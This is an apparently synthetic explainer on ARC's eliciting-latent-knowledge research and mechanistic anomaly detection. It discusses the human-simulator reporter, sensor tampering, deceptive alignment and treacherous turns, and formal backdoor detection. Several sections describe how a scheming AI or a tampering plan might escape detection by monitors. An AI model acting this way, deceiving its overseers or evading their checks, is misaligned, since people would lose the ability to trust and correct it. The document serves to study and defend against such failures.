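# Mechanistic anomaly detection as ARC's reply to the human-simulator problem in eliciting latent knowledge

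## The human-simulator counterexample and Christiano's change of question

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a machine-learning model to report what it represents as true, even when people cannot check the answer. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) set it out in December 2021. By the end of 2022, ARC had settled on an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which involves explaining why a model's outputs look good on trusted data, then flagging any new output that looks good because of a different internal mechanism. ARC developed this approach in response to one failure, in which a model trained to answer questions learns to say what a human would believe instead of what the model itself represents as true.

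### The vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has too many sensors and actuators for its owner to operate, so an AI operates them. The core of the AI is a predictor that takes what the camera has seen so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to human judges.

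How the good-looking video comes about makes no difference to this search. In Scott Alexander's retelling, in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photo of the diamond to the camera lens. The human observer sees a safe diamond and rates the outcome as good, so training pushes the AI towards helping thieves do this. This is sensor tampering, which means making the measurements look good without the measured thing being good.

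More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan may fool any set of sensors and because the owner would be buying the extra equipment to guard against the security system itself. They would rather extract information that the predictor already has. If it correctly forecasts what a hacked camera will show, its computation must include information about the hack.

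So they add a reporter, a second output component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?". Nobody can reliably answer these questions for the incomprehensible plans, but people can answer them for easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough to spot. The hope is that a reporter with a good record on easy cases will keep answering honestly on hard ones.

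### Two reporters, one score

To see how this could fail, suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human's has a single variable for the diamond's location.

One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches the predictor's variables for the points that contain diamond and converts the result into the human's terms. Another, the human simulator, ignores nearly all of those variables. It works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the video, including the part of the video that the predictor has forecast, and gives that conclusion as its answer.

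| Situation | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond untouched and in view | present | present | present |
| Thief takes it in plain sight | gone | gone | gone |
| Thief leaves a clumsy fake that people notice | gone | gone | gone |
| Thief leaves a fake that no human could notice | "present" (wrong), or no label | gone | present |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, a number measuring how far its answers are from the labels. On the first three rows the two reporters give identical answers, so their loss is identical and would remain so with a million more examples of the same kind. They differ only on the last row. If the humans leave that case unlabelled, it doesn't affect the loss. If they label it, they label it wrongly, and training penalises the direct translator for answering correctly.

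Christiano and colleagues claim only that it isn't obvious whether gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights) would find the honest reporter or the human simulator, and that this is reason enough to distrust the strategy. The counterexample doesn't prove that training will produce the human simulator. Wrong labels make the problem worse. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had emphasised them more in an earlier discussion of the same failure, but the ARC team thought they were the more manageable half of the problem. One could penalise only answers that a person is confident are wrong, or train a second AI to point out how a label might be mistaken. If 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. But even with perfect labels, the honest reporter and the human simulator would fit the training data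 equally well.

### Builder and breaker

The argument above is one round of a game that ARC uses as its research method. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a plausible world in which the strategy yields a bad reporter. The builder can try to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent. If that fails, ARC rejects the strategy, however unlikely the story is. But the counterexample must be clear-cut, meaning that the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong.

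Real neural networks are much messier than Bayes nets, so the test case can be criticized as too simple. The authors reply that some predictors might well reason this way some of the time, and that it would be odd for a method to work on a messy predictor but fail on a simple one. They insist on the worst case because they fear that a method that works for AI of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. Alexander warns in Astral Codex Ten that many of the objections this approach produces will seem "speculative or nitpicky or bizarre", and adds that the ARC team admits this.

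The builder next proposed collecting better data, in which a trusted person runs the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the footage using her knowledge of what she did. A reporter that mimics a fooled observer is now penalized. But one that makes the best inference it can using human concepts will also work out her tricks, so it again scores as well as the direct translator. The two reporters give different answers only when the AI uses something entirely outside human understanding, such as an unknown fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the camera's memory. No human operator could have deliberately included such a case in the training set.

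### Two penalties that fall short

When the data can't distinguish between two models, machine-learning researchers often add a penalty to the loss for some property of the model itself. The obvious property to penalise here is complexity. The human simulator has to contain an entire model of how people reason, whereas the direct translator only has to specify where each human concept is represented in the predictor. If the direct translator has the shorter description, penalising length favours it over the human simulator.

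The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The simulator's length depends on the human's net, which stays the same size, while the translator's length depends on the gap between the two nets, which has no obvious limit. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. Their predictor tracks individual cells, but their imaginary humans see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or drift. The translator must store the exact cell pattern of each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator must store a description of how the objects behave, and the length of that description grows more slowly. With large enough objects, the penalty can select the simulator.

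Training the reporter to answer only one question doesn't solve this, because even one concept may take longer to describe than the whole human model. The authors concede that their physical example, in which rigid bodies are replaced by molecules, atoms and fields, isn't realistic and couldn't go on for ever. They also think it plausible that translating out of existing deep-learning models is already complex.

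Penalising computation time looks more promising. The simulator has to run human inference from the start to answer even a simple question, while the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But in a predictor with ten trillion variables, the translator may have to visit a great many of them to look up the answer. The simulator is also slow only if the training cases are hard to infer. If they are fairly easy, its running time doesn't grow with the predictor, so the translator is slower when the predictor is large enough. Some inference problems are very hard, such as decrypting a message, but a case that is too hard for the simulator may also be too hard for the translator, and then it favours neither.

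"Failed" is a bit strong for this second penalty. ARC could not rule out some clever dataset on which direct translation is reliably quicker, and left the search for one as a line of research. But it had no assurance that such a dataset exists for every predictor. A year later, Christiano described the penalty-based approaches as "more reliant on some contingency", which seems fair, because whether they work depends on how large the predictor is and how hard its training cases are.

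### "For the normal reason"

Christiano changed the question in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (paulfchristiano, 2022), which presented joint work with Mark Xu on the AI Alignment Forum on 25 November 2022. He starts from a set of trusted cases in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. In the predictor's output on those cases, millions of pixels form a diamond, the cameras agree from different angles, and the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next. Something in the predictor produces this very specific pattern. When the predicted video for a new plan also shows a diamond, Christiano asks whether the diamond appears for the same reason. He does not try to show that training will favour the direct translator.

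Nobody has to label the new case or train a reporter to talk about it, so the tie between the two reporters never arises. The approach depends instead on what "reason" means, and ARC's post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* distinguishes two senses. A teleological explanation appeals to what the model is for. For example, the model predicts pictures of a diamond because training made it match reality, and in reality the cameras show such pictures. A mechanistic explanation takes the weights as given, regardless of where they came from, and accounts for how this computation on these inputs produces the pattern.

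Only a mechanistic explanation of the predictor's forecast can expose a theft. The teleological explanation is that the predictor forecasts a diamond because training made it match the cameras, and the cameras will show a diamond. This explanation works equally well whether the diamond is real or has been undetectably swapped for a fake.

The form of the mechanistic explanation depends on the predictor. A simple predictor might treat objects as basic and assume that they persist. A more elaborate one might simulate atoms and light, so that the diamond's persistence follows from the physics. For such a simulator, Christiano wants a heuristic argument that diamonds tend to stay put, meaning a reasoned estimate that further arguments can revise. This is weaker than a proof, which he doesn't expect anyone to derive from the simulator's weights.

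His main example uses the physical kind of predictor. On the trusted data, the image holds steady because the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change between frames. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture doesn't flicker, and both a human watching it and a human simulator would say that the diamond is safe. But the old explanation doesn't apply, because the arrangement of atoms did change. The image now holds steady because the robber studied the diamond and made a fake that reflects light in nearly the same way.

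Christiano also considers a replica that is perfect down to the position of every atom. The diamond is normally stable because small disturbances aren't strong enough to shift its atoms. In this case there was an enormous disturbance, which someone engineered to leave everything looking as it did before. ARC even suggests that if a robber's action leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason, one could define that action as "not stealing the diamond".

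Christiano hoped the same test would catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to further other goals that it may pursue once deployed.

### What the new question gives up

The reporter ARC sought in 2021 was supposed to answer any question a person could sensibly ask. The new test covers only one regularity, that the diamond appears on camera. It can indicate that something other than the normal mechanism is at work, but not whether the cause is a fake diamond, a hacked camera or an unfamiliar way of protecting the real one.

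This loss may not matter much for choosing between plans in the vault. Christiano and colleagues had already pointed out that an evaluator who learns that the video is misleading can reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked. But they also sketch a more ambitious scheme, in which people steer a powerful AI by asking about possible futures, such as whether a future version of themselves has had enough to eat. A check on one camera image wouldn't be enough for that. In a footnote to the 2021 report, they suggest that one trustworthy answer to one narrow question could help to train a general reporter, which would have to agree with it. However, the suggestion concerned narrow reporters, not anomaly detectors.

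The report already contained the idea of asking about normal reasons, in two places. An appendix on "narrow elicitation" argues that people chiefly need to know why the humans in a predicted future look safe. The ordinary explanation is that they are safe and that working sensors recorded them. The alternatives include moving pictures of humans, lookalike automata, and actors instructed to seem happy, and each looks normal only because someone did extra work to make it so. One of the appendix's examples closely resembles the fake diamond. If somebody removes a chair at 7:05pm and substitutes an identical one, it would be plainly wrong to explain the chair's unchanged look by saying that nothing had happened to it. In a comment on his own post, paulfchristiano called the new approach "quite similar" to this appendix.

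The other source is a proposal near the end of the report to examine the "reasons" for consistency. A reporter's answers should be consistent with each other. For example, if the diamond is in the room at ten minutes, it is probably still there at eleven. The direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's internal structure is, whereas the human simulator searches for a consistent story to fit the video. In 2021 ARC wanted to use that difference to choose between reporters. The 2022 post drops the reporter and applies the same idea directly to the predictor's output.

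This approach probably excited the team most in 2021, though they admitted they had no good answer to what a reason is. Eleven months later, ARC had shifted almost all of its ELK work to this approach but still had no adequate definition of an explanation. Replying to a commenter, paulfchristiano guessed that if the approach failed, it would most likely be because nobody could define explanations or because nobody could find them for the behaviours that matter.

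## How the detector compares a new case with the normal reasons

Even if ARC had π, a mechanistic explanation of why the predictor's videos so often show a safe diamond, it would still need a rule for deciding whether π covers the next video. Christiano gave a short one in the appendix to his 2022 post. It works better for thieves than for good plans that succeed in an unfamiliar way.

### What the detector measures

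ARC sets up the problem for any model. Let f be a function from inputs to real numbers, which runs the model and then measures one property of its output. In the vault, f(x) could be 1 if the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond for plan x, and 0 otherwise. On a trusted set D, f varies around its average, E[f]. Given a new input x*, the detector estimates how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the normal reasons, which explain the variation on D, and how much comes from something new. If the diamond looks safe in half of D and also looks safe in x*, the difference to explain is 0.5.

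Ordinary anomaly detection works on measurements. In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano's collaborator Mark Xu gave the example of a widget factory. Nobody at the factory knows what a bad widget looks like, but the average widget is good, so the factory throws out any widget that is several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. A competent thief would get past this check because the video of the fake diamond has ordinary pixels.

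MAD instead examines how f processes the input. An outlier can still be processed normally. For example, a model that has learned to add may use the same procedure on numbers larger than any it was trained on.

### The rule

ARC doesn't assume that D is perfectly clean. Even if D contains no actual tampering, tampering may have had some small chance of occurring, so the best explanation will include it as one reason among many. Nobody needs to know which of the reasons are bad. The people who prepare D only need an upper limit on how often the bad ones operate. The procedure is then:

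1. Find an explanation π of why the diamond often looks safe on D.
2. Choose a number ε larger than the probability of tampering and all other bad reasons on D.
3. Consider every sub-explanation of π, meaning a selection of its mechanisms with the others left out. Call a sub-explanation "plausibly good" if it still explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on D.
4. For a new input x* where the diamond looks safe, find the plausibly good sub-explanation that explains the least of this. That smallest amount is the score of x*, and a low score means a flag.

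In the simplest case π consists of N separate reasons, with probabilities p_1 to p_N, and only one operates at a time. A set of reasons is then plausibly good if its probabilities add up to at least (1 − ε)(p_1 + ... + p_N).

Taking the minimum makes the rule cautious. One of the plausibly good sub-explanations consists of all the good reasons and none of the bad ones, since leaving out the bad ones costs less than ε. If the diamond in x* looks safe only because of tampering, that sub-explanation accounts for none of it, and the score is zero. It doesn't matter that other sub-explanations cover both D and x*, as paulfchristiano confirmed in the comments on ARC's post. (A shorter summary of his in the same thread has the last step backwards, with a flag when the search fails to find a sub-explanation that covers D but not x*. This looks like a slip.)

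The method depends on what counts as a selection. ARC wants selecting mechanisms to resemble picking terms out of a sum rather than training a classifier that can accept or reject individual cases. If a selection could exclude individual cases, one could always construct a sub-explanation that covers every case in D and excludes only x*. It would lose nothing on D, so it would be plausibly good, but it would explain nothing about x*. The detector would then give every new input a score of zero and flag it.

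Charlie Steiner, another commenter, worried that the detector was really a second AI, which might need a third AI to check it. The reply was that there is no second AI. Finding an explanation and finding a sub-explanation are both problems in NP, roughly those whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so one could verify the results without trusting whatever produced them. Christiano conceded that if ARC ran these searches with the same AI techniques it was trying to monitor, the worry about deception would apply again.

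### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, exactly one of five reasons applies to each case in D where the diamond looks safe.

| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of D | Result with ε = 0.01 | Share of a cleaner D | Result with ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.500 | pass | 0.504 | pass |
| The lock holds | 0.300 | pass | 0.300 | pass |
| A guard intervenes | 0.191 | pass | 0.191 | pass |
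| A rare honest defence works | 0.004 | flag | 0.004 | pass |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.005 | flag | 0.001 | flag |

With ε = 0.01, a plausibly good sub-explanation must cover at least 0.990 of the cases, so the reasons it leaves out can account for at most 0.010. Tampering accounts for 0.005, so some plausibly good sub-explanation leaves it out, and the rule flags any new case that depends on tampering. The guard accounts for 0.191, so every plausibly good sub-explanation must include it, and the rule passes a new case where the guard stops a thief.

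But the rare honest defence is worth only 0.004, and the rule flags that too. Adjusting ε doesn't help. It has to be above 0.005 to catch tampering, and any such ε also lets the detector drop a reason worth 0.004. Setting ε to 0.003 would clear both the honest defence and the tampering. In this simple setting, the rule only compares each reason's frequency with ε, so it can't clear an honest reason that is rarer than tampering without also clearing the tampering.

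Better data does help. If the owner prepares D more carefully and cuts tampering to 0.001, with the other 0.004 going to cases where nobody tries to steal the diamond, she can set ε to 0.002. The normal reasons must then include the honest defence but can still leave out tampering. She has to be right about the 0.001, though, because the rule provides no way to check her choice of ε. If the true share of tampering were 0.003, the detector would treat tampering as normal.

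### False alarms on familiar ground

ARC gives a more extreme example, in which a billion different kinds of object permanence, all equally important, keep the diamond looking the same from moment to moment, and ε is one in a billion. The detector then can't distinguish an ordinary case that depends on kind number 79,927,168 from tampering. ARC considers such errors mild and manageable. The two remedies are to make ε smaller or to have the AI produce a range of plans whose reasons occur about as often as they did on D, so that dropping any one reason loses very little across the whole range.

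Xu was similarly unworried about new cases from the same distribution as D. With a million trusted samples, only about one new case in a million should involve a mechanism absent from them. The detector could flag every unfamiliar mechanism, and people could take their time examining each one and add the harmless ones to an approved list.

Flagging anything that never varied in training breaks down when the world changes. In Xu's example, a model's training data all came from before 2024, so the detector would raise an alarm at the new date. Filan asked about an AI journalist covering something like the brief mutiny in Russia in the summer of 2023. Xu hoped the journalist would keep watching its cameras and describing what they showed, which would count as the same mechanism applied to new events. Filan then asked about an AI in the Russian military command, which has to work out what to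 do when part of its own army rebels. He suspected that a notion of "same reasoning" loose enough to cover that case might also cover an AI that had been waiting all along for its chance to take over.

### Good plans that have no precedent

Christiano noted that the problem is worse if D contains no attempted robberies. A clever new way of stopping a robber is then as unfamiliar as a hacked camera, and the detector may rate the two as equally anomalous. He wrote that the method may "work too well", but he still thought it worth pursuing. An AI restricted to familiar mechanisms for getting the diamond onto the camera might still do superhuman things, and in applications such as catching deceptive alignment, it may be enough to flag unfamiliar situations and have people look at them.

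The commenter Vaniver thought this understated the difficulty, because the important cases are typically ones where people want something done for an unusual reason. Nobody can check that a new drug cures a cancer for the normal reason if nothing has ever cured that cancer. Vaniver allowed that the answer to "is the patient healthy?" might have a normal reason even when the cure doesn't.

Building on that, Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but need not remain healthy for the normal reason. Xu similarly said that the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason but could be in the room for any reason. Xu and Filan imagined the devil demanding a game of chess for the diamond. The vault's AI has only ever built walls, but it should be free to play chess as long as the picture of the diamond afterwards still comes from a diamond.

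The detector therefore needs to ignore how the diamond came to be safe and examine only how the diamond's safety led to the picture. Xu first suggested applying the test only to the predictor and whatever recognises diamonds in its output, leaving out the part of the AI that chooses actions. Filan objected that someone would have to locate those parts inside a network trained as a whole. Xu agreed that the suggestion wasn't very plausible and moved on to another.

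### Two sensors and a shared cause

ARC thinks the problem can't be solved with only one sensor. The absence of thieves, the diamond's presence and the light reaching the lens all lie on one causal path to the picture, so "the normal reason for this picture" could mean any of them. A second sensor could single out the diamond's presence. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate. The camera and the plate work differently, but the latest cause their readings share is the diamond's presence. A thief who tampers with each sensor separately produces the same readings without that shared cause.

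In an example Xu gave Filan, the diamond is present in half of the training cases, so each sensor reports a diamond half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report a diamond in a quarter of cases, but they do so in half. Their covariance, the probability that both report a diamond minus the product of the separate probabilities, is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the presence or absence of the diamond explains it.

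The revised rule applies to the event that both sensors report a diamond. As before, a sub-explanation must account for at least 1 − ε of this behaviour on D. It must now also account for each sensor's reading on x* separately. Among the sub-explanations that meet both conditions, the detector looks for the one that least explains the two readings occurring together.

Xu admitted that this sounds absurd, since if the camera shows a diamond and the plate registers one, obviously both detect one. But a heuristic argument needn't include every obvious conclusion. The step from "each" to "both" can be a separate mechanism, and a sub-explanation may omit it if it was seldom needed on D.

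His example has five levers, each costing a dollar to flip. Flipping the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth turns on the camera's reading, and the fifth turns on the plate's. An AI looking for a cheap plan will flip the last two. In training, stray noise occasionally set off one sensor or the other but almost never both at once, so a sub-explanation can leave out that case and still account for 99.9% of the behaviour. When the AI flips levers four and five, this sub-explanation accounts for each reading but not for why both occur together, so the detector flags the plan. The detector doesn't flag building the wall, because the sub-explanation has to include the wall and the diamond it saved to explain either reading, and it already had to include the link from a diamond to both sensors reporting one to reach 99.9% on D.

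This answers the chess problem well, but it assumes that tampering reaches the sensors by separate routes. Filan pointed out that an AI trying to make both sensors show a diamond is a shared cause of both readings, and that if the AI is competent, there is good reason to expect it to succeed. Xu replied that the explanation must include what the AI actually did to each sensor, because wanting a result doesn't bring it about. He also said he was confused about this area.

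Filan was also concerned that honest improvements change how the sensors relate to each other, as when an AI keeps the people watching the cameras healthy and alert or makes electronics more reliable. Xu's fallback was to let people upgrade the sensors themselves, slowly. A sixth camera would not be used in the test until they had assembled a new trusted set that included it.

Christiano was more confident in the choice of research problem than in this repair, which ARC had mostly put aside until it knew how explanations would work.

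### Nanobots and half-finished tampering

David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very sceptical of its plans. He explained why in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), three posts that ARC recommends to readers who want to understand the objections. He warns that he never fully understood Christiano's and Xu's thinking. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher writing for ARC has since added that Matolcsi's posts leave out much of what is now central to the work.

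Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. The vault's AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond drops back into place. No trusted case involved nanobots. He doubts that anyone could draw a boundary that counts this rescue as normal and sensor tampering as anomalous.

According to Matolcsi, the rest of ARC agreed that a detector based only on a set of examples would probably raise false alarms in cases like this, but they disagreed with him about how often. He expected an alarm whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill, while his colleagues thought it would take something more outlandish. He wasn't sure the disagreement meant much, since nobody had an algorithm to test. Someone from ARC, commenting on the sequence, listed false positives in MAD among the biggest objections, but added that Christiano still thought ARC could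 overcome them.

ARC's later proposal, as Matolcsi describes it, relies on tampering being fragile. Suppose an honest AI defends the vault and somebody deletes half of its actions. It might never lock the door, and the robber might take the diamond, but both cameras would show the empty plinth. If the AI was tampering, the same deletion might leave only one camera doctored, so that one shows a diamond and the other an empty plinth. The detector would therefore use the predictor to find what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only part of its plan, and flag the plan if any part of it led to contradictory pictures. A plan's novelty doesn't affect the result, so the nanobots could pass.

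Matolcsi thinks this is clever and might sometimes be useful, but he has four doubts about it.

- Nobody knows how to do it, and he can't see why heuristic arguments would help. If the plan were in English, one could simply delete half the sentences. Even with a plan in a language only the AI understands, he would expect crude deletions, or noise added to the AI's internal activity, to reveal something. He supports such experiments, but they don't need ARC's theory.
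- The number of possible partial plans grows exponentially with the number of actions. This worries him least, because an efficient search could probably cope.
- The AI might hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. Carrying out half of the hiring will probably lead to complete tampering or none, with no contradiction to notice.
- The robber might be the one tampering. An honest AI then has to defend every camera, and if somebody deletes half of its defence, the robber gets to half of the cameras. The pictures contradict each other and the detector flags the honest AI.

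Matolcsi reports that ARC accepts the case of the tampering robber as a problem and has no solution to it. For hired saboteurs, he understood ARC's answer to be deleting parts of the explanation instead of physical actions, for example the step in which the hired people reach the second camera. He never worked out how this was supposed to be done. A genuine defence of the diamond also depends on gravity staying constant, and he does not know whether the predicted pictures would still agree if one deleted that part of the explanation.

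In a 2026 reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC discusses an AI that builds another AI. ARC concedes that the owner would be uncertain whether the new system was aligned, and offers no guarantee that it would be. The reply doesn't explain how the detector should treat the plan to build the new system, and it doesn't mention the hired people.

Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, still believes that explanations will help define an AI's goals in terms of what causes the sensor readings. But he writes in a footnote to *Returning to ARC* (2026) that ARC hasn't spent much time on this idea recently, because the bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all.

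## Whether deception and tampering have a mechanism that can be told apart

ARC's detector depends on a claim that Christiano called fuzzier and more philosophical than the rest of the plan. He proposed that if the model knows something unusual is happening on a new input, such as tampering, then at least one small heuristic argument that explains the training behaviour won't apply to that input.

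### Can π outlive the diamond?

Christiano was answering objections in the comments on ARC's 2022 post, including Ramana Kumar's point that people and the detector would use different explanations. People think the diamond looks safe because it is there and the cameras work, while the detector's explanation, π, is about circuits in the predictor. The part of π that corresponds to object permanence may only describe circuits that behaved like object permanence on the trusted data, or the predictor may have an alien concept of a diamond that people would reject if they understood it. π could then still explain the safe-looking picture after the real diamond had gone.

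Christiano pointed out that the rule searches for a sub-explanation that doesn't account for the new case. Even allowing the predictor's concepts to be as strange as Kumar liked, he couldn't construct a case where the approach failed. He asked what was happening in the world to make the diamond look undisturbed, and which circuit would naturally account for both an ordinary diamond staying put and this new event. He set aside cases where the predictor is wrong about what the camera will show, since further training can correct those.

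He tentatively thought that Kumar's scenario can't happen, because he had searched for an example and failed to find one. He admitted that a more precise answer needed a clearer notion of explanation.

Kumar also argued that the approach was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would require the predictor to know that the diamond was unsafe while the usual explanation still applied. But if knowing this means having a different explanation, ARC has ruled out counterexamples by definition without solving the problem.

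Christiano answered that one can look for cases where a model intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms but no heuristic argument separates them. One can also avoid the word "know" and look for a trained model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with the sensors, where no heuristic argument separates the tampering from normal behaviour. If ARC ever builds the detector, anyone can test it on planted examples. So the claim is hard to test now because its main term is not yet defined, which is a weaker complaint than Kumar's.

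### A model that decides to be honest

Vikrant Varma offered a more concrete counterexample. Suppose a model has read ARC's post on anomaly detection and reasons deceptively throughout training. That reasoning helps produce its good answers, so π has to include it. When the model later betrays its owners, it uses the same reasoning, so nothing looks anomalous.

Christiano's reply treats the deception as a question that the model asks itself, "Should I tell the truth, or do a treacherous turn?", and goes as follows:

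1. On the training data the answer is always "tell the truth", and any good explanation has to include this fact.
2. Replace the answer with the constant "tell the truth". The model's behaviour on the training data stays exactly the same.
3. So there is a sub-explanation that contains the constant and leaves out the deliberation, and it still explains the training behaviour.
4. On a new input the model believes that the diamond will be stolen, decides to lie, and reports that it will stay. With the constant in place, the sub-explanation predicts an honest report of the theft. It doesn't explain the lie, and the detector flags it.

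ARC's post makes the same argument about a video predictor that secretly wants paperclips and predicts accurately only to survive. In training, its answers vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed, but in deployment its answers vary with its strategy.

As with tampering, this method can detect lies only if they are rarer than ε on the trusted data. If the model lied in 2% of trusted cases and ε is 0.01, lying counts as one of the normal reasons for its answers.

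David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that a scheming AI's betrayal has a different mechanism from its good behavior. A schemer always does whatever currently helps it gain power in the long run, so it behaves well in training and later betrays its owners for the same reason. A definition of "the usual reasons" narrow enough to exclude the betrayal may again cause false alarms in unfamiliar situations. He adds that a schemer may already have committed small, invisible acts of subversion in training, so the betrayal isn't entirely unprecedented.

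Christiano's reply to Varma suggests an answer to the main objection. In a 2023 AXRP interview with Filan, Xu described a model that keeps checking whether it would get away with murder. In training the answer is always no, so an explanation that replaces the check with a constant "no" still accounts for all the good behaviour, but not for the murder. This only works if the explanation includes why behaving well served the model's goal. "It did what helped it gain power" would be too coarse. Nobody has shown that ARC's explanations would have the right level of detail, and replacing the check with a constant doesn't help against a scheming model that already misbehaved often enough on the trusted data.

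### Letting a slow model define the anomaly

Because it is so unclear what should count as an anomaly, ARC often works on a simpler problem that Matolcsi calls safe distillation. A trusted model T reaches its answers slowly, through long chains of written reasoning. A smarter model U learns to give the same answers much faster, but U may be a schemer that will stop cooperating once deployed. The detector has to flag when U's answer differs from the one T would have given, and it can't just run T because it has to finish in about the time U takes.

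Defining an anomaly as any disagreement with T removes the philosophical question. Detecting these disagreements also looks possible in principle, because U could solve the same problems as T, so the information needed to predict T's answer should be somewhere inside U.

Matolcsi doesn't see how to use T. As he understood it, the vague plan was to match parts of U's computation with parts of T's that play an equivalent role. In his chess example, T could be the minimax algorithm, which works through every possible continuation and takes exponential time, while U is a strong chess network. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching U's activations with steps of an exhaustive search. He is nearly as pessimistic about realistic cases, where T writes out long chains of thought or uses Google Search, and U answers at once. He concludes that having T hardly helps, because ARC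 would still have to detect anomalies from a set of examples.

I think the chess case is a fair objection to matching the two models part by part. It leaves open whether some other use of T would work.

### Primes and their impostors

Two mechanisms might differ in a well-defined way that no fast program can detect. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses the conjecture that whenever a computation can produce the same output by two clearly distinct mechanisms, an efficient algorithm can determine which one produced it.

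In many examples, the mechanisms can be told apart. In Conway's Game of Life, for instance, a cell at the edge of the grid may come alive because a glider (a small pattern that travels diagonally) reached it or because of a much rarer pattern, and looking at the grid shows which. The hardest case ARC has found comes from testing whether a number is prime.

The Fermat test for a number n picks a random smaller number a, computes aⁿ, and passes n if dividing the result by n leaves a remainder of a. Every prime passes. Most composite numbers fail after a try or two, but a few, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

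A number n passes the test for every a when it has no repeated prime factor and, for each prime factor p, p − 1 divides n − 1. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is n itself. The number 561, whose prime factors are 3, 11 and 17, meets it only because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. Both pass the test, but for different reasons.

Better tests can separate primes from Carmichael numbers. The Rabin–Miller test uses the fact that when n is prime, 1 and −1 are the only square roots of 1 modulo n. For example, 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ both leave remainder 1 when divided by 561, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is an extra square root of 1, so 561 can't be prime.

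ARC asks what would happen if the Fermat test were the only available test for primality. Someone who wanted a prime with another property that is rare among primes but common among composites could search for numbers that pass the test and end up with a Carmichael number, which is composite. Likewise, an AI that searches for actions predicted to put smiling faces on camera could end up tampering with the cameras if its predictor had no practical way to distinguish real happiness from a convincing image.

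In this situation the predictor arguably "doesn't know" whether the people are real. Christiano's claim about knowledge could therefore be true even if the detector failed. ARC does not want to excuse the failure on those grounds, because the AI would still be choosing competent actions that disempower humanity.

The better primality tests support the conjecture less than they seem to. People knew the Fermat test long before they had a test that was both reliable and fast, and there is no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into such a test automatically. A learning algorithm might find the Fermat test and then fail to improve on it. ARC would be more optimistic if the stronger test could be written as a small addition to the weaker one, for example by pointing to parts of the Fermat test and randomising them. ARC thinks this is plausible for one of the modern tests but hasn't done it.

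ARC called the conjecture its "plan A" and knew of no pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that lacked a known way to tell them apart. But the post gives only "maybe a 20% chance" that some formal version is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The conjecture would have to hold for every possible circuit, which is a lot to expect, and it is hard to search for counterexamples while "distinct mechanisms" has no definition.

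If the conjecture is false, other approaches are also limited, because gradient descent can't train an honest reporter to make a distinction that no efficient program can make, and interpretability research can't uncover it either. ARC's fallbacks are to make fooling the sensors harder than doing the real task, to catch whatever part of the AI is deliberately trying to tamper, or to show that a dangerous AI must understand its situation too well for a case like the primes to arise.

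### The backdoor game

ARC also studied a version of the problem precise enough for proofs. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game between an attacker and a defender, whose method of detection the attacker knows in advance:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function f, which answers 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs.
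2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives the wrong answer on x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to work out which.

The defender can read the function's full code. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases perfectly symmetrical.

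With unlimited computing time, whether the defender can win depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker can use, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and otherwise can't be sure of winning. To win, the defender learns a new function from a small sample of the suspect function f*'s answers, repeats this many times, and takes a majority vote on the input in question. This works because a small sample will usually miss the few inputs where f* is wrong. With the constants in the proof sketch, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time when the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million.

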